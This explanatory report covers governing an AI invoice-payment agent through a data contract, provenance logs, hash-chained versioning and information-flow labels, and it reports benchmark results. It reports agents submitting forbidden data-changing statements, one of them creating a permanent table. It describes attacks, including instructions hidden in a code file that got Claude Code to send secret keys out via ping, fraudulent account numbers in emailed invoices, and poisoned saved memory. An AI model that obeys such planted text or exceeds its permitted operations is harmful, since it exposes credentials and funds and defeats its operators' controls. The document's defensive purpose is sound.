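Ye wrote a data contract that explained the tables, defined 14 measures in words and SQL, and listed the five tables the agent could read and eleven forbidden operations, such as deleting data. Four models then worked under four conditions:

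- With the *schema* alone, the agent had plain database tools and could see how the tables were structured.
- With the *manual*, it had the same tools and the benchmark's own documentation pasted into its prompt.
- With the *hollow contract*, it had nine special tools, an instruction to look up definitions first, and the rules on tables and operations. A script had emptied every description and formula, so the lookups returned nothing useful.
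- With the *full contract*, it had the same tools and rules, and the descriptions and formulas were back.

The hollow contract separates the value of the explanations from the value of the structure around them. These are the shares of hard questions that the agents answered correctly:

| Model | Schema | Manual | Hollow contract | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 22.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
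| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 42.9% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 77.4% |

Restoring the text added 26 to 36 percentage points. The empty structure added 0 to 5 points over the bare schema on the first two models and 14 to 15 on the other two. So the explanations accounted for most of the gain on every model, although the stronger models also gained from the tools and the procedure.

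The full contract also beat the manual, by 14 to 45 points, even though Ye wrote it from the manual. Ye attributes this to the agent being able to fetch the rule it needed with one lookup, whereas with the manual it had to find the same rule in a 24,000-character prompt. The queries seem to support this. On questions that required six particular fee rules, GPT-5.6 expressed all six in 98% of cases with the contract and 4% with the manual.

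However, the manual never mentions one of those six rules, which is that some fields use an empty list, not a blank, to mean "applies to everything". Ye found this in the data and wrote it into the contract. Reading it the other way changes the answers to 87 of 97 payment questions. Part of the contract's lead therefore comes from Ye settling an ambiguity that the other agents had to discover for themselves. Ye acknowledges this and did not test a contract without such interpretations. The result is encouraging for someone writing a contract, because settling ambiguities in advance is much of the job, but it doesn't show how much the lookups themselves helped.

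Agents also misapplied rules they had fetched. Ye turned the contract's formulas into ready-made database views, which gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. Given the contract's text instead, GPT-5.6 got 94.9% of these questions right and GLM only 60.8%. The gap supports Song's advice to leave explicit business rules, such as the approval limit, to code.

The experiment also recorded attempts to change the database. Agents without the contract's rules submitted 166 data-changing statements, spread over 26 tasks. Two of these tasks ended with changes to the database. In one, the agent had made a temporary table, lost it because each call opened a new connection, and switched to a permanent one. It was only trying to finish its work, and it got the answer wrong anyway. Agents with either version of the contract submitted no such statements, so the validator, the code that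 would have blocked them, never had to. (On GLM, a defect made it reject some harmless counting queries.)

This is good evidence that a clearly stated rule deters a cooperative model, but weaker evidence about the effect of the rule alone, since the agents with a contract also had different tools and a set procedure. GPT-5.6 never tried to change data under any condition. The test also involved no attackers, and an emailed invoice may well come from one. The company should put the rules in the prompt and keep the validator.

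The results come from one benchmark in one domain. Of its 332 hard questions, 294 concern fees, and on the others the contract had no detectable advantage over the manual. On easy questions, all four models did better with the manual. Ye ran each model once, and a near-repeat with GLM changed the verdict on 94 of 401 questions, though overall accuracy hardly moved. Ye also had to reconstruct the answer key, which made the scores for hard questions a few points too high. Under the benchmark's official grading, GLM still scored 51.9% with the contract and 18.8% with the manual. None of the questions tested whether an agent respects limits on whom to trust or what to disclose, so the experiment is stronger evidence for writing good definitions than for the rest of a context contract.

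### The contract for the invoice agent

The invoice agent's contract therefore starts by defining the fields that could mislead it. Each numbered clause is marked "code" if a program can check it by comparing records, "judgment" if a person or a model has to assess compliance, or "both" if it has parts of each kind. The dates and time limits are examples.

```
CONTRACT   Supplier invoices, version 1.0
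DECISION   Pay one invoice or refer it to a reviewer
OWNER      Head of accounts payable
PARTIES    Finance (payment policy)
           Purchasing (vendor directory, purchase orders)
           IT (mailbox, harness, payment service)
MEANINGS   Invoices include tax, but purchase orders do not.
           A blank account field means the lookup failed.
```

SOURCES AND SCOPE (read-only)
 1  code      System prompt and tool descriptions: versions IT approved
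 2  code      Payment policy: the version in force
 3  code      Vendor directory: this vendor's name, account number
              and date of last confirmation
 4  code      Purchase orders: the order the invoice cites, if it
              belongs to this vendor
 5  code      Email: this message and its attachment
 6  code      Nothing else, unless a reviewer allows one search of the
              purchasing channel for this vendor's name

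EVIDENTIAL TRUST
 7  both      Account: directory. Approval limit: policy.
              Goods and price: purchase order. Amount billed: email.
 8  code      Maximum age: directory entry, 12 months since confirmation;
              chat, 30 days; policy and order, read again before payment
 9  code      Lookup fails, finds nothing or is too old: do not pay,
              name what is missing, refer
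10  code      Account numbers differ: pay neither, show both with their
              sources, refer
11  judgment  Other conflicts: follow clause 7 if the difference has a
              harmless explanation; otherwise refer

INSTRUCTION AUTHORITY
12  code      The system prompt and accounts-payable staff may direct
              the agent within these terms
13  code      The policy sets the approval limit. A higher limit counts
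              only after finance confirms it.
14  judgment  No other source gives the agent instructions

PERMITTED USE AND RECIPIENTS
15  code      Pay only into the account in the directory
16  code      Pay without approval only up to the policy's limit, adding
              up all payments for the invoice. Above it, a reviewer
              approves the account and the amount in the queue.
17  code      Account number: payment service, approval screen and
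              model provider only
18  code      Vendor, at the address on file: invoice number and payment
              date, in a fixed template
19  code      Reviewer: invoice, order and a reason from a fixed list
20  judgment  A note may explain the reason. It covers this invoice only.
21  judgment  Conclude only whether accounts match, amounts agree,
              approval is needed or something suggests fraud

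MEMORY
22  code      Load no saved memory and save none

LOGGING
23  code      Record every read (source, version, time), payment, message,
              refusal and approval. Identify accounts by directory entry,
              not by number.

EXPIRY
24  code      Access for an invoice ends when the case closes, or after
              30 days
25  code      The contract ends on 31 December 2027, or earlier if the
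              owner withdraws it. Open invoices then go to a reviewer.
```

The contract binds the departments that supply the data and the people who run the software. The agent isn't a party because it can't take on an obligation. If the directory contains entries that nobody has confirmed for years, purchasing has to fix them.

Putting all the clauses in one place also exposes gaps between them. The age limit in clause 8 depends on the date of the last confirmation, so clause 3 has to include that date as well as the vendor's name and account number. Clause 18 needs the vendor's email address, but the harness can fill that in without showing it to the agent.

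For the 7,200-euro invoice, clause 10 stops the payment, and clause 16 would have required approval anyway. Once purchasing confirms the new account and updates the directory, the account satisfies clause 15. After the reviewer approves the payment, clause 18 lets the agent email the vendor the payment date.

### Clauses that code can and cannot check

Of the 25 clauses, 20 are marked "code", though the program to enforce them may not exist yet. Some of these clauses also depend on a small judgment made earlier. Clauses 3 and 4, for example, limit the agent to "this vendor", so something or somebody must first identify the vendor. If the model takes the name from the email, it may confuse two companies with similar names. The harness can avoid this by looking up the purchase order number and taking the vendor from the order. A fraudster who cites a genuine order then only brings up the genuine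 vendor's account.

In clause 7, the payment service can take the account from the directory and the limit from the policy without involving the model. But to decide whether the invoice's "consulting, phase 2" is the work described in the order, someone has to read both documents.

Nobody can directly check compliance with clause 14, but other clauses limit the consequences of a breach. An agent that obeys the email still can't pay into another account (clause 15) or send the number on file to a stranger (clauses 17 and 18). The note in clause 20 is easier to misuse. It lets the agent mention a suspicious detail that the fixed list of reasons doesn't cover, but a manipulated agent could also use it to reassure the reviewer. The approval screen should therefore take the account numbers from the records, not the note.

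Clause 21 is the vaguest, especially the words "something suggests fraud". A stricter version would drop them, but then the agent would not be allowed to point out that the letterhead looks wrong. The vagueness seems worth accepting here because the worst likely result is an unnecessary referral.

For clauses like these, Song grades the run after the agent has finished. Ordinary code checks whatever it can, and a model grades the rest against written criteria that the team has compared with experts' judgments. A run passes only if it passes both parts. The grader may also return "indeterminate", which counts as a failure for rules about safety or abstaining. For rules about quality, the team leaves indeterminate results out of the score and reports them separately. Song wants every rule about safety, authority or missing evidence to have a check in code, because model graders share the weaknesses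 of the models they grade. Clause 14 meets that standard only indirectly, through the payment and disclosure clauses.

At this length, the contract's terms fit easily into the system prompt, so the problem of rules buried in a long manual hardly arises.

### What agreements with vendors add

Clause 17 lists the model provider as a recipient because a company that uses a hosted model sends the provider the whole context with every call. That includes the account number, even if the agent never mentions it. Clause 22 is similarly limited because the harness can refrain from saving memory but can't delete the copies a provider keeps. The company has no enforcement point on the provider's computers, so it needs a legal agreement with the provider.

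*Legal and Contractual Frameworks for AI Systems*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls for a contract with every provider of a model or an MCP server before the company adds it to its list of approved providers. The contract must cover data handling, retention and deletion, and intellectual property, and must oblige the provider to protect its supply chain and report breaches. FINOS describes the risk that a company loses control over data it no longer holds. For the invoice agent, these requirements apply to the model provider and, if it runs an MCP server, to the outside supplier of the tool in the inventory. Otherwise, an unvetted tool could receive vendor data under terms that nobody in finance has read.

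Morgan Lewis adds terms for after the agent goes into service. The vendor can commit to keeping audit logs, which the company needs because its own log ends where the data leaves its systems. Customers may also ask for notice of material changes to the model or its data sources. This matters most for the judgment clauses, since a new model may classify different discrepancies as harmless. Some agreements include a "kill-switch" right, which lets the customer suspend the agent immediately even if the vendor disagrees. The technical arrangements have to support that right. If only the vendor can switch the agent off, the head of accounts payable can withdraw the contract under clause 25 and still have to wait for the vendor to act.

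The company can also send the provider less. If the directory returns only "match" or "no match", the provider never receives the stored number either. The company can then delete "model provider" from clause 17, and it no longer depends on the provider's promise to delete its copies of that number.

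## Recording where information came from and which version was used

Clause 2 of the invoice agent's contract restricts it to the payment policy in force. To check this six months after a payment, an auditor has to know which text the agent read. A log entry that names only "payment policy" doesn't identify the text, because the company has two documents under that name with different limits. Clause 23 therefore requires a record of the source, version and time of every read.

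### What a provenance record needs

Those three items aren't enough to check the rest of the contract. A fuller record of one read might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the payment policy | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Finance department's payment policy | Whether the contract allows this source |
| Version | 2 | Whether this version was in force |
| Author | An analyst in finance | Whether the author was entitled to write it |
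| Approver | The head of finance | Whether a second person accepted the limit |
| Time read | 8 March, 10:42 | Whether the agent read the policy again before payment |
| Output | Referral of invoice 4417 | Which decision the text may have influenced |

The log doesn't need to name a document's author and approver if it identifies the version, because the document's own history records them. It is easier to forget to log which output each read was used for. An agent may process hundreds of invoices a day, and unless the log records an invoice number with each read, nobody can tell which reads belong to which decision. *Context Engineering* also proposes recording the trust level of each source, so that an auditor can still see which rule applied at the time if the company later changes the contract.

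The harness can log only what it receives. Search systems usually split documents into short passages, and a passage from the middle of a policy may not include the version number. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* recommends that every passage carry a source, a version, a timestamp and an access scope, and that the system reject any passage without them. It also warns that a search index can go out of date unnoticed. If finance updates the policy and the job that rebuilds the index fails, the agent keeps retrieving the old text. The company should monitor when the index was last successfully rebuilt, not just when the document last changed.

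The same article says the log should show why an agent acted. In its example, a bank's agent approves a $2.4 million letter of credit in about 30 seconds, and a regulator asks for the reason six months later. A list of database queries wouldn't show that reason, so the article recommends recording each step, its result and the agent's reasoning. The harness can observe the steps and results directly, but the reasoning is the model's own account and may be wrong.

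The article also points out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. An invoice agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but an auditor may well ask about a payment more than six months after it was made.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard vocabulary for such records, in 2013 so that different systems could exchange them (W3C, *PROV-Overview*, 2013). In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), an *entity* is a thing such as a document, and an *activity* uses entities and generates new ones. An *agent* in PROV is any person, organization or program with some responsibility for an activity. In the invoice example, the activity "check invoice 4417" used the email and version 2 of the policy, and generated the referral. The accounts-payable agent carried out this activity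 on the company's behalf.

In PROV, each version of a document is a separate entity linked to the one it revises, so the two payment policies stay distinct in a record. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the model to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents. PROV specifies how to express a record, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is true or unedited.

### How ContextNest manages a collection of documents

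*ContextNest* specifies a "vault", a collection of documents for agents to read, and comes with open-source software. It opens with a case much like the invoice, in which a procurement agent approves a vendor under a risk threshold that the company had replaced long before. No record shows which version the agent read.

Suppose finance lowers its approval limit from 10,000 to 5,000 euros. An analyst edits the policy, a text file whose header lists its title, type, tags, version and author. The type, one of eight, indicates how an agent should use the file. For example, a "persona" file describes how an agent should behave, and a "glossary" file defines terms. The new version of the policy starts as a draft, and agents can't retrieve drafts.

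If the company has switched on "governed" mode, a steward with the role of reviewer then has to approve the version, and nobody can approve their own. Stewards are people responsible for a single document, a folder, a tag or the whole vault, and an assignment to a single document takes precedence over broader ones. By default, governed mode is off and a new document counts as approved as soon as someone creates it, so the company gets a version history without any review.

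The agent finds the policy with a *selector*, a query over tags and types. For example, `#payments + type:document` returns every published document that meets both conditions. The same selector always returns the same result for the same state of the vault, because the software doesn't rank documents or measure how similar they are to a question. Selectors work only if people tag the documents correctly.

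Publishing a document adds an entry to its history and creates a *checkpoint*, a list of the version numbers of all published documents at that moment. An auditor can use the checkpoint to reconstruct the whole vault as it was then, including documents the agent could have read but didn't.

Every read produces a trace record with the document's address, version and author, the checkpoint, and the times of the last edit and of the read. The specified fields don't identify the output, so the company would have to add the invoice number.

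### Detecting a change to an old version

The version history is useful as evidence only if people can't quietly rewrite it. ContextNest protects it with *hashes*. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. ContextNest uses the function SHA-256 and computes a *chain hash* h for each version n:

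h(n) = SHA-256( h(n−1) : c(n) : n : editor : time )

Here c(n) is the hash of the version's content, and a fixed starting text replaces h(n−1) for the first version. Each chain hash therefore depends on all the versions before it.

Suppose the payment policy has since gained a third version, which keeps the 5,000-euro limit and names a deputy approver. An employee paid 7,200 euros without approval while version 2 was in force, and now changes the limit in version 2 to 10,000 euros to make the payment look proper. The hashes in this table are shortened and invented:

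| Version | Limit | Stored chain hash | Chain hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 euros | 4e1c | 4e1c |
| 2 | 5,000 euros, changed to 10,000 | 9b70 | 2c8f |
| 3 | 5,000 euros | d352 | 81fa |

A program that recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at version 2. If the employee replaces the stored hash of version 2 as well, the mismatch moves to version 3. If they replace both, the chain is consistent again, but the old checkpoints still contain 9b70 and d352. Backdating an edit or changing the editor's name breaks the chain in the same way, because the hash includes the date and the name.

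Someone who can write to every file can defeat this protection. The formula contains no secret, so that person can recompute all the hashes and then the checkpoints. ContextNest acknowledges that a person with write access can change both content and hashes. The company can detect such changes by regularly copying the latest checkpoint hash to a system that the vault's administrators can't change, because a rewritten history would no longer match the copy.

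Even then, the chain detects changes but doesn't prevent them. If someone alters the current policy, the agent may read it and make a payment before anyone runs the check. It is safer for the harness to verify the document before each use. ContextNest's developers planned experiments on both tamper detection and verification before use, but had not completed them when they published the paper in June 2026, so for now the case for detection depends on how the chain works.

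The chain also doesn't show that the content is true. If a reviewer approves a policy with a typing error in the limit, the hashes protect the error just as they would the correct figure. They don't prove who made an edit either, since the editor's name is only text unless the editor signs the record digitally.

Despite these limits, ContextNest offers more than most agent systems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few report protecting the traces against tampering.

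### Two small experiments

Misha Sulpovar, the paper's first author, designed and ran ContextNest's experiments and has a financial interest in PromptOwl, the company that owns the software. The test materials are public, so others can repeat at least the stale-version test.

That test used a small, invented collection of technical documents. Sulpovar gave six of them an archived version that contradicted the current one on five facts, and wrote a question about each of the 30 facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered from the documents that each method retrieved, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. Sulpovar ran the keyword search, a standard method called BM25, once with the archived versions in its index and once without.

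| Method | Correct answers | Average input, in tokens (small units of text) |
|---|---|---|
| ContextNest selector | 29 of 30 (97%) | 215 |
| Keyword search, current and archived versions | 28 of 30 (93%) | 655 |
| Keyword search, current versions only | 27 of 30 (90%) | 725 |

When asked which error format the company's programming interfaces use, the model confidently described the old one because keyword search had retrieved the archived document. But keyword search did slightly worse overall without the archived versions, so outdated documents can't explain the whole gap. For a question about severe incidents, keyword search missed the right document both with and without the archived versions, while the selector found it through its tags. An agent in real use would have to choose suitable tags itself, which the experiment doesn't appear to test.

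These differences amount to one or two questions. In an earlier run of ten questions without contradictory versions, keyword search answered nine correctly and the selector eight. The selector used about two-thirds fewer tokens in both runs, probably because keyword search always returned three documents, while a well-chosen selector often needs only one.

The other experiment tested whether a repeated search returns the same documents. Sulpovar generated 1,060 documents from ten templates and ran each of 50 questions 20 times. The overlap between two sets of results, A and B, is their *Jaccard similarity*:

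J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap equals 1 when the sets are identical. Selectors and keyword search both scored 1 on every question. The third method, a vector index, represents texts as lists of numbers and looks for those closest to the question. Its results varied for 40 of the 50 questions (80%), and its mean overlap across all questions was 0.611. This score sounds worse than it is, because each search returned three documents, and two sets that share two of their three documents score only 2/4 = 0.5. On the worst question, however, the mean overlap was 0.21.

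Sulpovar rebuilt the vector index after every five runs, with the documents in a new order, and used a faster but less thorough search setting. Sulpovar considers these conditions realistic, but the result doesn't show how stable an unchanged index or a more thorough search would be, or whether the variation led to wrong answers. It also isn't a reason to prefer selectors to keyword search, which was just as stable.

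If the harness logs which versions an unstable search returned, an auditor can read those versions without repeating the search. ContextNest specifies such a log for these searches, so its conclusion that they can't provide traceability seems too strong. Repeatable selection is more useful for testing, when engineers need the documents to stay the same so they can tell whether a change to the agent altered its decision.

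### Tracing the decision on the invoice

For the 7,200-euro invoice, the harness might write this log:

```
INVOICE 4417, 8 March
10:42:03  read   email 88120
10:42:04  read   payment policy, version 2, checkpoint 41
10:42:06  read   purchase order 2093, version 1
10:42:06  read   vendor directory, entry 312, version 4
10:42:15  refer  account numbers differ; amount above limit
```

The auditor looks up version 2 of the policy, verifies its hash and finds the 5,000-euro limit. Checkpoint 41 shows that version 2 was the published version at the time, so the agent was right to refer the invoice, even if finance has since raised the limit to 8,000 euros.

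The log is even more useful after a mistake. Suppose the 7,200 euros had been paid without approval. If the log listed version 1, the harness supplied the archived policy, and engineers would have to fix the document search. If it listed version 2, the agent had the right limit, and the payment service failed to enforce it. Without the version number, the company might spend weeks rewriting the agent's instructions when the fault was in the document search. The harness must write the log because a model may misreport what it read.

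The vendor directory must be handled separately because it is a live system rather than a document in the vault. ContextNest stores instructions for fetching live data and logs a hash of the result. An auditor who has a copy of the directory entry can use the hash to confirm that the agent read that exact text, but nobody can recover a lost entry from its hash. The specification includes an option to keep copies, for 30 days by default, but the developers had not implemented it by June 2026. Such copies would also contain account numbers, which clause 17 allows in only a few places. Having the directory number its own versions, as in the log above, is simpler and keeps the account number out of the log, as clause 23 requires.

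Rules in code need provenance too, and *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* recommends linking each rule to the passage it came from. If engineers copy the 5,000-euro limit into the payment service and finance later edits the source passage, the link lets software detect the change and queue the rule for review. A person then has to judge whether the rule should also change.

### What summaries lose

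The log lists everything the agent read, but it doesn't show which source supports which sentence in the note to the reviewer. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influenced it. A false entry in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without justifying it. Wang and colleagues call a connection a *candidate* link when the record shows only that content could have flowed from a source into a claim.

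Summarizing several sources makes these links harder to recover. According to Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, summarizers tend to merge repeated facts, hide disagreements between sources, and credit one document when several support a statement. "The vendor's account has been confirmed" might come from the directory, the email or both, and the reviewer needs to know which. *PaperTrail* (2026), which deals with questions about scholarly papers, breaks both the papers and the answer into separate claims and matches them, so readers can also see which of the papers' claims the answer omitted.

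One could ask the model to name the evidence for its answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested this by giving the model only the sentences it had named and asking the same question again. GPT-4o gave its original answer again in 74% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 65% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. These models are old, but the test works for any model.

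Lin and colleagues propose searching for a passage that passes it. If L(T, Q) is the model's answer to question Q from the full text T, they look for a part P of the text such that

L(P, Q) ≡ L(T, Q)

where ≡ means that the answers are equivalent. P is *minimal* if removing any single sentence changes the answer. Removing sentences one at a time took over two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens, and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. Their system, BLIP, finds a minimal passage at a cost comparable to that of the original question.

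Such a passage shows where an answer can come from, not whether the answer is correct. If the model reports the new account number from the email, the minimal passage may be a single sentence of that email. It would omit the directory entry that contradicts the email, because the model can give the same answer without that entry. BLIP can find several minimal passages, which helps when two sources agree, but a reviewer also needs to see sources that disagree.

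Guan's system, CAMS, attaches the sources before it writes the summary. A model first breaks each document into short claims and copies an exact quotation for each. Ordinary code searches the document for the quotation and discards the claim if it can't find a close enough match. The system then groups claims that mean the same thing, flags contradictions, and gives each group an identifier. The model writes the summary from selected groups and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used. The system drops sentences without valid identifiers.

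This guarantees that every sentence leads to a specific piece of source text, but the text may not support the sentence, since the model may have misread the quotation or grouped two different claims together. In the evaluation, people judged 89% of the system's claims fully supported, compared with 82% and 68% for two other methods.

When several documents supported a statement, CAMS found 64% of them, compared with 38% for the strongest rival. It also reported 61% of the known conflicts between sources, compared with 22% for that rival. People needed 9 seconds to check a claim with CAMS, compared with 31 seconds when the summary cited whole passages. Most of that saving came from citing shorter pieces of text, which the rival also did. CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single request for a summary, and Guan tested it only on English news.

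A system that misses 39% of conflicts shouldn't be relied on to notice that two account numbers differ. Under Clause 10, code compares them. For the agent's short note, the company could use only the quotation step, in which the agent attaches an exact quotation to each statement and the harness checks that the quotation appears in a version listed in the log. Guan didn't test this step on its own. It would catch invented quotations, but a genuine quotation from the email would prove only that the sender claimed to have a new account.

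## Enforcing the contract by tracking how information flows

The log for invoice 4417 shows that the agent read the vendor's directory entry at 10:42, but the log could not have stopped the agent from mailing the account number to a stranger a minute later. Clause 17 forbids that, and so far the company has enforced it with specific measures, such as the fixed template for messages to vendors. *Information-flow control* is a more general method. Software labels each piece of information, carries the label along as the agent works, and checks it before the agent sends anything or takes an action.

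### Why a check on reading is not enough

An access check, like a check on the stated purpose, applies only when the agent opens a source. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls access control a gate.

One of its case studies concerns the coding agent Claude Code. An attacker hid instructions in a code file, telling the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and send them out through `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but by mistake it let `ping` run without asking. Since the agent was allowed both to read the settings file and to run `ping`, stopping the theft required a rule that connected the two steps and prevented text from that file from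 reaching outside computers.

An attack on the invoice agent might not need hidden instructions. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that an agent can carry out exactly the steps its user intended and still pay an attacker, if the attacker supplied the account number. A filter that searches emails for hidden instructions would not flag such an invoice.

### What a label contains

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, define a label as a pair

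L = (R, t)

R is the set of recipients who may see the information, and t is its trust level, taken from an ordered list such as low < high. The contract's trust entries supply the levels. When the agent combines two pieces of information, the result gets the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Only people who may see both pieces may see the result, and the result is no more trustworthy than its weaker source.

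Each half of the label comes from a report by MITRE, a US research organization. The *Bell–LaPadula* model of 1973 protects confidentiality by keeping sensitive data away from destinations not authorized to receive it. The *Biba* model of 1977 protects integrity by keeping low-trust data from influencing actions that require better evidence.

A tool call has requirements of its own. Suppose it would deliver information to the recipients Q and needs at least the trust level m. The call passes if

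Q ⊆ R and t ≥ m

Under the combination rule, a label can lose recipients or trust but never regain them. With two possible recipients and two trust levels, a label can become more restrictive at most three times. After that, reading more information doesn't change the label, but nobody is allowed to receive the labeled information and the agent isn't allowed to use it for any important action.

### One label for the whole context

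Suppose finance and the vendor may both see the email, which has low trust, while only finance may see the directory entry, which has high trust. ("Finance" includes the payment service and the approval screen here.) After the agent has read both, the combined label is

({finance, vendor} ∩ {finance}, min(low, high)) = ({finance}, low)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that keeps a label of this kind for everything the planning model has seen. According to Girrens and Wang, FIDES checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments.

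A payment requires high trust, so the low trust label blocks payment into the new account given in the email. It also blocks payment into the account on file, because the model requesting the payment has read the email, which may have influenced the request. The vendor is no longer a permitted recipient, so the agent can't send it the stored account number, or even the payment date.

FIDES can reduce this damage by storing a value in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name, so the value doesn't affect the context's label. If the harness hides the directory entry, the agent can still write to the vendor. If the harness also hides the email and a separate model without tools extracts the order number, the planning model's context keeps its high-trust label.

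### A label on each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is built on this separation. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a Python program without seeing any untrusted data, and a second, quarantined model processes that data without access to tools. An interpreter runs the program, records which values depend on which, and checks the company's policies at every tool call.

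Each value then has its own label. The account number from the directory is ({finance}, high), and the one from the email is ({finance, vendor}, low). Clause 18 lets the vendor receive the payment date, so the date is ({finance, vendor}, high). The two methods lead to different results:

| Action | One label for the context, nothing hidden | A label on each value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into the account in the email | Blocked | Blocked |
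| Pay into the account in the directory | Blocked | Passes |
| Send the vendor the account on file | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send the vendor the payment date | Blocked | Passes |

The finer method allows the two actions the company wants. The labels don't replace the rest of the contract, though. On their own, they would let the agent pay into the old account, but clause 10 stops this payment because the account numbers differ.

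The second row of the table also depends on an exception. The harness uses the order number in the email to find the directory entry. If the system applies the combination rule strictly, a lookup result inherits the label of the search term, so even the directory's account number would get low trust. The payment passes only if the company allows an order number from an email to select a record. The contract does allow this, since clause 4 gives access to whichever order the invoice cites.

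A decision can also carry information. If the program pays only when the email says "urgent", the email has influenced the payment even though no word from it appears in the payment order. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, therefore lowers the trust assigned to every step inside such a branch. It also checks both branches in advance, because either one might run.

More detailed policies give the company more chances to make mistakes. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can require an argument to come from a particular source, which a simple comparison of levels can't express. But the protection then depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool, instead of on one uniform rule.

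### Exceptions and who may authorize them

No company could work with labels that can only get narrower, so it needs *releases*, which are authorized exceptions. Zhou and Zhang define the two kinds: *declassification* lets restricted data out, and *endorsement* lets low-trust data influence a protected decision. Clause 18 is a standing declassification, because payment records are otherwise for finance only. Someone in purchasing endorses a vendor's new account number by phoning the vendor, confirming the number and entering it in the directory.

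The manager's approval of the 7,200 euros permits one payment and doesn't make the email any more trustworthy. Prudentia, a planning system built on FIDES, keeps permission to trust data separate from approval of an action. If the company confused the two, a manager's click on "approve" could mark the fraudster's account number as trusted for every later payment.

A model can't authorize a release, and neither can the source that would benefit from it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says a policy must authorize every relaxation of a restriction. A digital signature can support such a decision by proving where a document came from, but it doesn't prove that the document is correct.

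Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, ties each exception to one exact tool call, including its arguments. If the account number in a payment order changes after the manager approves the order, the payment needs a new approval. Each approver, whether a person, a fixed rule or another model, has a mandate that limits what it may approve. An approval works once and does not change the labels.

FlowSeal, the defense by Shim and colleagues, allows a release only if the data's owner consents or a separate model judges that the outgoing text reveals nothing from the protected records. This model receives only those records and the proposed text, not the conversation in which someone might be manipulating the agent, and outputs "safe" or "blocked". The researchers prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorized recipient unless this model makes a mistake. The guarantee therefore depends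 on the model's judgment, but the model has a much narrower question to answer than the agent otherwise would.

### Continuing after a block

An agent that gets an error message usually tries something else, often reading more sources. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more can never fix a block caused by low trust or a missing recipient, because each new source can only narrow the label further.

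When APPA blocks a call, it therefore searches for registered ways to make the call possible and reports them to the agent. The agent may first have to complete a step, such as matching the invoice to an order, or get approval for this one call. An approved program may be able to remove the sensitive part of the text. The agent can also do the risky reading in a *branch*, a temporary copy of its context that the harness discards afterward.

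For the invoice, a branch could read the email and return only an order number, an amount, and a yes or no for whether the sender mentions a new account. The agent fixes this form before the branch reads anything, and the form can't contain free text, so a planted instruction can't reach the main context. The branch starts with the main context's label, because otherwise the agent could use the branch to remove restrictions it already had.

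A manipulated branch can still return a false amount in the right format. Kravchenko and colleagues leave the company to decide whether to trust the returned values, and a payment agent should compare the amount with the purchase order before trusting it. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its outside actions, such as sending an email.

APPA checks each call before it runs and again when the result comes back. The first check has to consider the label the call would produce. One test tool, for example, reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single operation. A monitor that checked only the context's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

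### Carrying labels into the next session

Clause 22 keeps the invoice agent from saving any memory. If a company wants its agent to remember earlier work, untrusted data from one task can affect a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details, which include an account number inserted by an attacker. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday, and the agent uses that account number in the payment. If the agent saved the number without its label, nothing marks it as untrusted.

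SPA saves every result together with its label. When the user makes a new request, the planning model receives only a description of each saved result, such as "invoice details, with amount and account". The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a program checks the labels throughout that plan. SPA retrieves the actual values, with their saved labels, only when the plan runs.

SPA rejects an unsafe plan and doesn't let the model revise it, which prevents an attacker from using repeated rejections to find a plan that passes. But if SPA rejects the plan for a harmless request, the user has to start again.

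### What enforcement costs and what it stops

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, has 97 tasks in four suites. The developers of FIDES reported a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Newer measurements show much larger losses of usefulness.

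Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, in *Language-Based Agent Control*. An ELBA agent writes programs in Haskell, whose compiler can reject a program before it runs if it breaks certain rules. For labels, ELBA uses a Haskell library that researchers have studied for years. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the agent read something and then decide what to do next. ELBA's agents took about three times as long as CaMeL's in total.

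The table shows each system with its label checks off and on. Ranges cover the models tested.

| System and benchmark | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| SPA, AgentDojo split into several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
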